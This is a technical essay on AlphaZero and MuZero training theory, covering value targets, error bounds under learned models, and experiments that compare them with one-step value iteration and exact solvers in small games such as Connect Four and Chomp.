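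Search values could still be better targets for other reasons, such as lower noise. Suppose the search policy wins 75% of the games from some position and loses the rest. The position's value is 0.5, but each result is 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.87. A root value doesn't have this noise from the rest of the game, though it inherits the network's errors. In Willemsen and colleagues' experiments, search-based targets beat game results. This fits the recommendation but doesn't confirm the theorem behind it, because lower noise could also explain the result.

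The theorem does apply to targets that bootstrap, such as MuZero's on Atari, where the discount is 0.997. If a ten-step return ended in the network's stored value, the factor γ^m + γ^h would fall below 1 only for searches more than 1,170 steps deep. MuZero uses the search value instead, so it already follows the recommendation. AlphaZero variants for single-player problems often bootstrap too. For example, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) train their value network on n-step returns in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*.

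Bootstrapping also makes divergence possible. AlphaZero's value targets lie between −1 and 1 whatever the network predicts, so errors in its values can't produce ever-larger errors the way they did in the linear examples.

### Planning with a learned model

MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the game's rules or a simulator. One part of its network turns the observation into a hidden state, another predicts the next hidden state and reward for a given action, and a third predicts the policy and value of a hidden state. Training unrolls the model for five steps along real sequences of actions and corrects only the predicted rewards, values and policies, so the hidden states don't have to resemble real states. The search uses the list of legal moves only at the root, and it can continue past the end of a game.

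None of the bounds so far covers this, but a simple extension shows what changes. Suppose the model's states correspond to real states, and one backup in the model differs from T by at most η for every value function the search computes. Let e be the error of the leaf values. Each backup multiplies the existing error by at most γ and adds at most η. An exact h-step search in the model therefore returns values within

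γ^h e + η(1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ)

of v*. This equals η/(1 − γ) + γ^h [e − η/(1 − γ)], so greater depth lowers the bound only if η is less than (1 − γ)e. At a discount of 0.997, the model's one-step error has to be less than 0.3% of the value error. With an exact model, η is zero and greater depth always lowers the bound.

The experiments are consistent with this account. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds and tested it with searches of up to 10 seconds. Its strength kept rising with search time, and it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. On Atari, the average score rose only slightly with more simulations, levelled off at around 100 and then declined a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate on Atari. Search may also have little to add there, since MuZero played well even with a single simulation,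 when it chose actions from the policy network alone.

Tamassia and Böhmer studied the opposite case, in which the model is correct but the network is out of date. They trained an agent to cross an 8 × 8 maze and then moved the gaps in the walls. The old network still gives a high value to the square in front of a gap that is now closed. Each simulated bump into the wall lowers that value only through discounting, so halving it takes 69 bumps at γ = 0.99.

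Their remedy is a much deeper search. The program drops the exploration bonus, keeps part of the tree from the previous move, and cuts off any path that returns to a state it has already visited. Each change alone helped only modestly, but together they made the agent nearly optimal with few simulations. This agrees with the bound above for η = 0 and large e, although blocking loops also saves simulations at any depth.

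### How much search training needs

MuZero can still learn with a surprisingly large δ. On Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of simulations per move and tested them all with 50. Networks trained with more simulations improved faster, but even six per move, fewer than the number of available actions, were enough to learn an effective policy.

The MuZero paper also tests a version on Ms. Pac-Man that has no search and replaces MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, which bootstraps from the highest action value. With the same network size and amount of training, this version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. It matched the final score of R2D2, a leading program without search, so a poor implementation is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison changes the model, the policy target and the value target together, so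 it can't show which of them is needed for the higher score.

### What the map leaves out

In the theory, the evaluation step estimates the value of the current policy, but AlphaZero and MuZero also train on games played by earlier policies. MuZero plays with a copy of the network that is updated every 1,000 training steps, and for board games it samples training positions from the latest million games. The result of an old game is an unbiased sample of the old policy's return. On Atari, the search value at the end of each value target also comes from an old network.

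A variant called MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on old positions with the latest network to get fresh policy targets and search values. With 200 million frames per game, its median Atari score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best earlier method trained on as much data. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh targets.

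Exploration biases the game results, as Willemsen and colleagues argued. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the root and, at least early in the game, draws moves in proportion to their visit counts, whereas in matches it plays the most-visited move. The bias can be large in sharp positions. Suppose a player wins only by finding the single correct move ten times in a row, and loses after any other move. If exploration leaves a 95% chance of the correct move each time, the player wins about 60% of the games. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the average result is about 0.2, although the position is worth 1.

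Training also never finishes a fit, because the network takes only some gradient steps on recent data before the data change. AlphaZero's policy and value outputs share most of their weights, so the two fits compete for the network's capacity, whereas the theory treats the errors δ and ε as separate numbers.

The sup-norm bounds require small errors in every position, but self-play supplies positions the program tends to reach. With exact solvers, one can measure how much this mismatch matters in small games, and two studies from 2026 used them to compare AlphaZero-style programs with perfect play.

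### One-step value iteration against AlphaZero

The one-step program of Boige and colleagues is value iteration in self-play, with m = 1 and h = 1. Their AlphaZero used the same code and network body, and the same number of training positions and gradient updates. They trained it with five search budgets, from 32 to 512 simulations per move, and tuned its exploration constant. The one-step program explored by playing a random move 30% of the time. They trained the one-step program 20 times and each version of AlphaZero five times.

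They used the solvers to measure value error, regret and error rate. Value error is the average distance between the network's value and the true value on a fixed set of positions. Regret is the average value the program loses through its choice of move. The error rate is the share of games against a perfect player in which the program gets a worse result than the opening position allows.

| Measure | Connect Four | 7 × 7 Hex |
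| --- | --- | --- |
| Value error | lower than AlphaZero's at every budget | lower than AlphaZero's at every budget |
| Regret and error rate | close to the strongest AlphaZero | lower than AlphaZero's at every budget |
| Training time | about 2 hours, against 3 hours to 2 days | about 20 hours, against 20 hours to 4 days |

The training times come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide. Boige and colleagues also counted network passes, counting each backward pass as three forward passes. By that count, the one-step program uses the equivalent of at most 23 forward passes to generate each new Connect Four position and later train on it, while AlphaZero with 512 simulations uses 528.

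AlphaZero's values improved with more simulations, as one would expect if a smaller δ brings the search policy closer to optimal play. But the value error isn't a fair comparison of the two programs, because it measures the distance to v*, which repeated one-step backups are meant to approximate. AlphaZero's value network is instead trained to predict the average result of its own self-play, including exploratory moves, so it would have a positive value error even if it fit those results perfectly.

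The runs that use the one-step program's values in AlphaZero's search are therefore more informative. In these runs, the error rate fell at every search budget in both games. In a plain minimax search of Connect Four, without a policy network, both sets of values gave better play at greater depth, and the one-step program's values remained clearly better. So the difference in accuracy does affect play. The swapped program is useful as a test, but it plays inefficiently because it has to run two networks.

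Boige and colleagues generated the synthetic games as random trees, from the root down, so that every value was known in advance. The trees were 20 moves deep with two choices per move, 10 deep with five, or 5 deep with 20. The one-step program had a lower value error than AlphaZero on all three kinds. The two programs' moves differed less in quality on the deepest trees, where AlphaZero's search could make up for inaccurate leaf values.

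### What the comparison implies for m and h

Deeper search and longer rollouts reduce the number of rounds, but exact value iteration needs at most 42 rounds for Connect Four even with one-step backups. The one-step program collected 16,384 positions per round and trained for about 9,400 rounds. Its store of a million training positions holds about 61 rounds of data, so it replaced the whole store roughly 150 times. When a program can run this many rounds with little compute per round, reducing the number needed has little advantage, while the noise in complete game results remains a drawback. At least in these games, training needed neither a large m nor a large h, though search during play was still useful.

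The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of m, because the two programs differ in more than how they treat exploratory moves. They also visit different positions, and only one program's network has to learn a policy as well. Willemsen and colleagues varied AlphaZero's value targets, so their comparison is better evidence about the target itself.

None of the 20 runs diverged in either solved game, although the program combines all three parts of the deadly triad. But in the synthetic games, too many updates harmed stability, so Boige and colleagues made fewer passes over the data.

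Boige and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that alternating moves may limit the buildup of overestimates. Suppose a player has two equally good moves, and the estimate of each is independently too high or too low by 0.1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is too high by 0.05 on average. With a single decision-maker and no discounting, each further backup adds another 0.05. In a two-player game, an overestimate for one player is an underestimate for the other, so the next backup cancels it, and the average error alternates between 0.05 and 0.

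Silver and colleagues had earlier argued for tree search on the grounds that averaging over many leaves cancels the network's errors, whereas minimax carries the largest ones to the root. The one-step program takes a maximum at every backup and still learned accurate values, so this problem seems smaller in these games than their argument suggests. The failure of Q-learning on Ms. Pac-Man would also fit the hypothesis, since that game has a single player, but the two experiments differ in many other ways.

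Small games leave several difficulties of larger ones untested:

- **Length.** The worst-case loss from an error of ε in every value was 882ε over the 42 moves of Connect Four. By the same formula it is 20,000ε for a game of 200 moves.
- **Number of moves.** A one-step lookahead on a full Go board takes up to 362 evaluations, nearly half of AlphaZero's 800 simulations, and spreads them evenly over good and bad moves.
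- **Exploration.** Occasional random moves may never find a strategy that requires a long and precise sequence.

In Othello and 9 × 9 Go, the larger games in the study, the one-step program improved steadily during training but still lost to MiniZero. Without a solver, those matches measure strength against one opponent and don't show how far either program is from perfect play. Boige and colleagues did not test chess or full-size Go.

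### Strong play and perfect play

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, asked how often a trained AlphaZero plays the best move according to an exact solver. They used Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. To keep the win from a winning position, a player must leave the opponent in a losing one, and often only one or two moves do that.

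They trained three networks for each game, recorded 60 self-play games for each setting, and also tested random positions. The table gives the share of best moves for plain AlphaZero and for a version with an extra training term that rewards agreement with the solver.

| Game | Plain, full games | Plain, random positions | With solver, full games | With solver, random positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
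| Connect Four | 79% | 59% | 85% | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 61% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47% | 40% | 100% | 83% |

Plain AlphaZero played no perfect games in any of these settings. On both Chomp boards, its first move was always wrong. On square boards, it found the best move on every winning turn in the games Kong and colleagues show, but square Chomp has a simple strategy of mirroring the opponent's moves. Giving the network the last three positions instead of one did not help on the rectangular boards.

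The solver-trained version has the same network and search as the plain one, and it made no mistakes in 60 games on the 10 × 11 board. So the network can represent perfect play along the lines of play in those games, and the plain version's errors there must come largely from its training targets or from too little training. In the random positions on that board, however, the solver-trained version chose a best move in only 29 of 35 cases. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect self-play never reaches many such positions. This is a case of the coverage problem in which the mistakes can be counted, though 35 positions is a small sample.

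Kong and colleagues also checked how often the game result contradicts the solver. In plain AlphaZero's Connect Four games, the player to move went on to win from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver scores as lost, because the opponent made a mistake later. A value network trained on such results learns the wrong sign for those positions. In Chomp, the player to move won from only 3% to 4% of lost positions, but this figure leaves out winning positions that the player went on to lose. With both errors counted, the result has the wrong sign for 8 of the 23 positions in one 9 × 10 game that they print move by move.

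These programs trained very briefly by the standards of the field. The Connect Four runs used 14,000 self-play games, or at most 590,000 positions, while Boige and colleagues' runs used more than 150 million positions. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. The Connect Four solver also ranks faster wins higher, so a move that wins more slowly counts as a mistake. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what AlphaZero's loop would converge to with much longer training.
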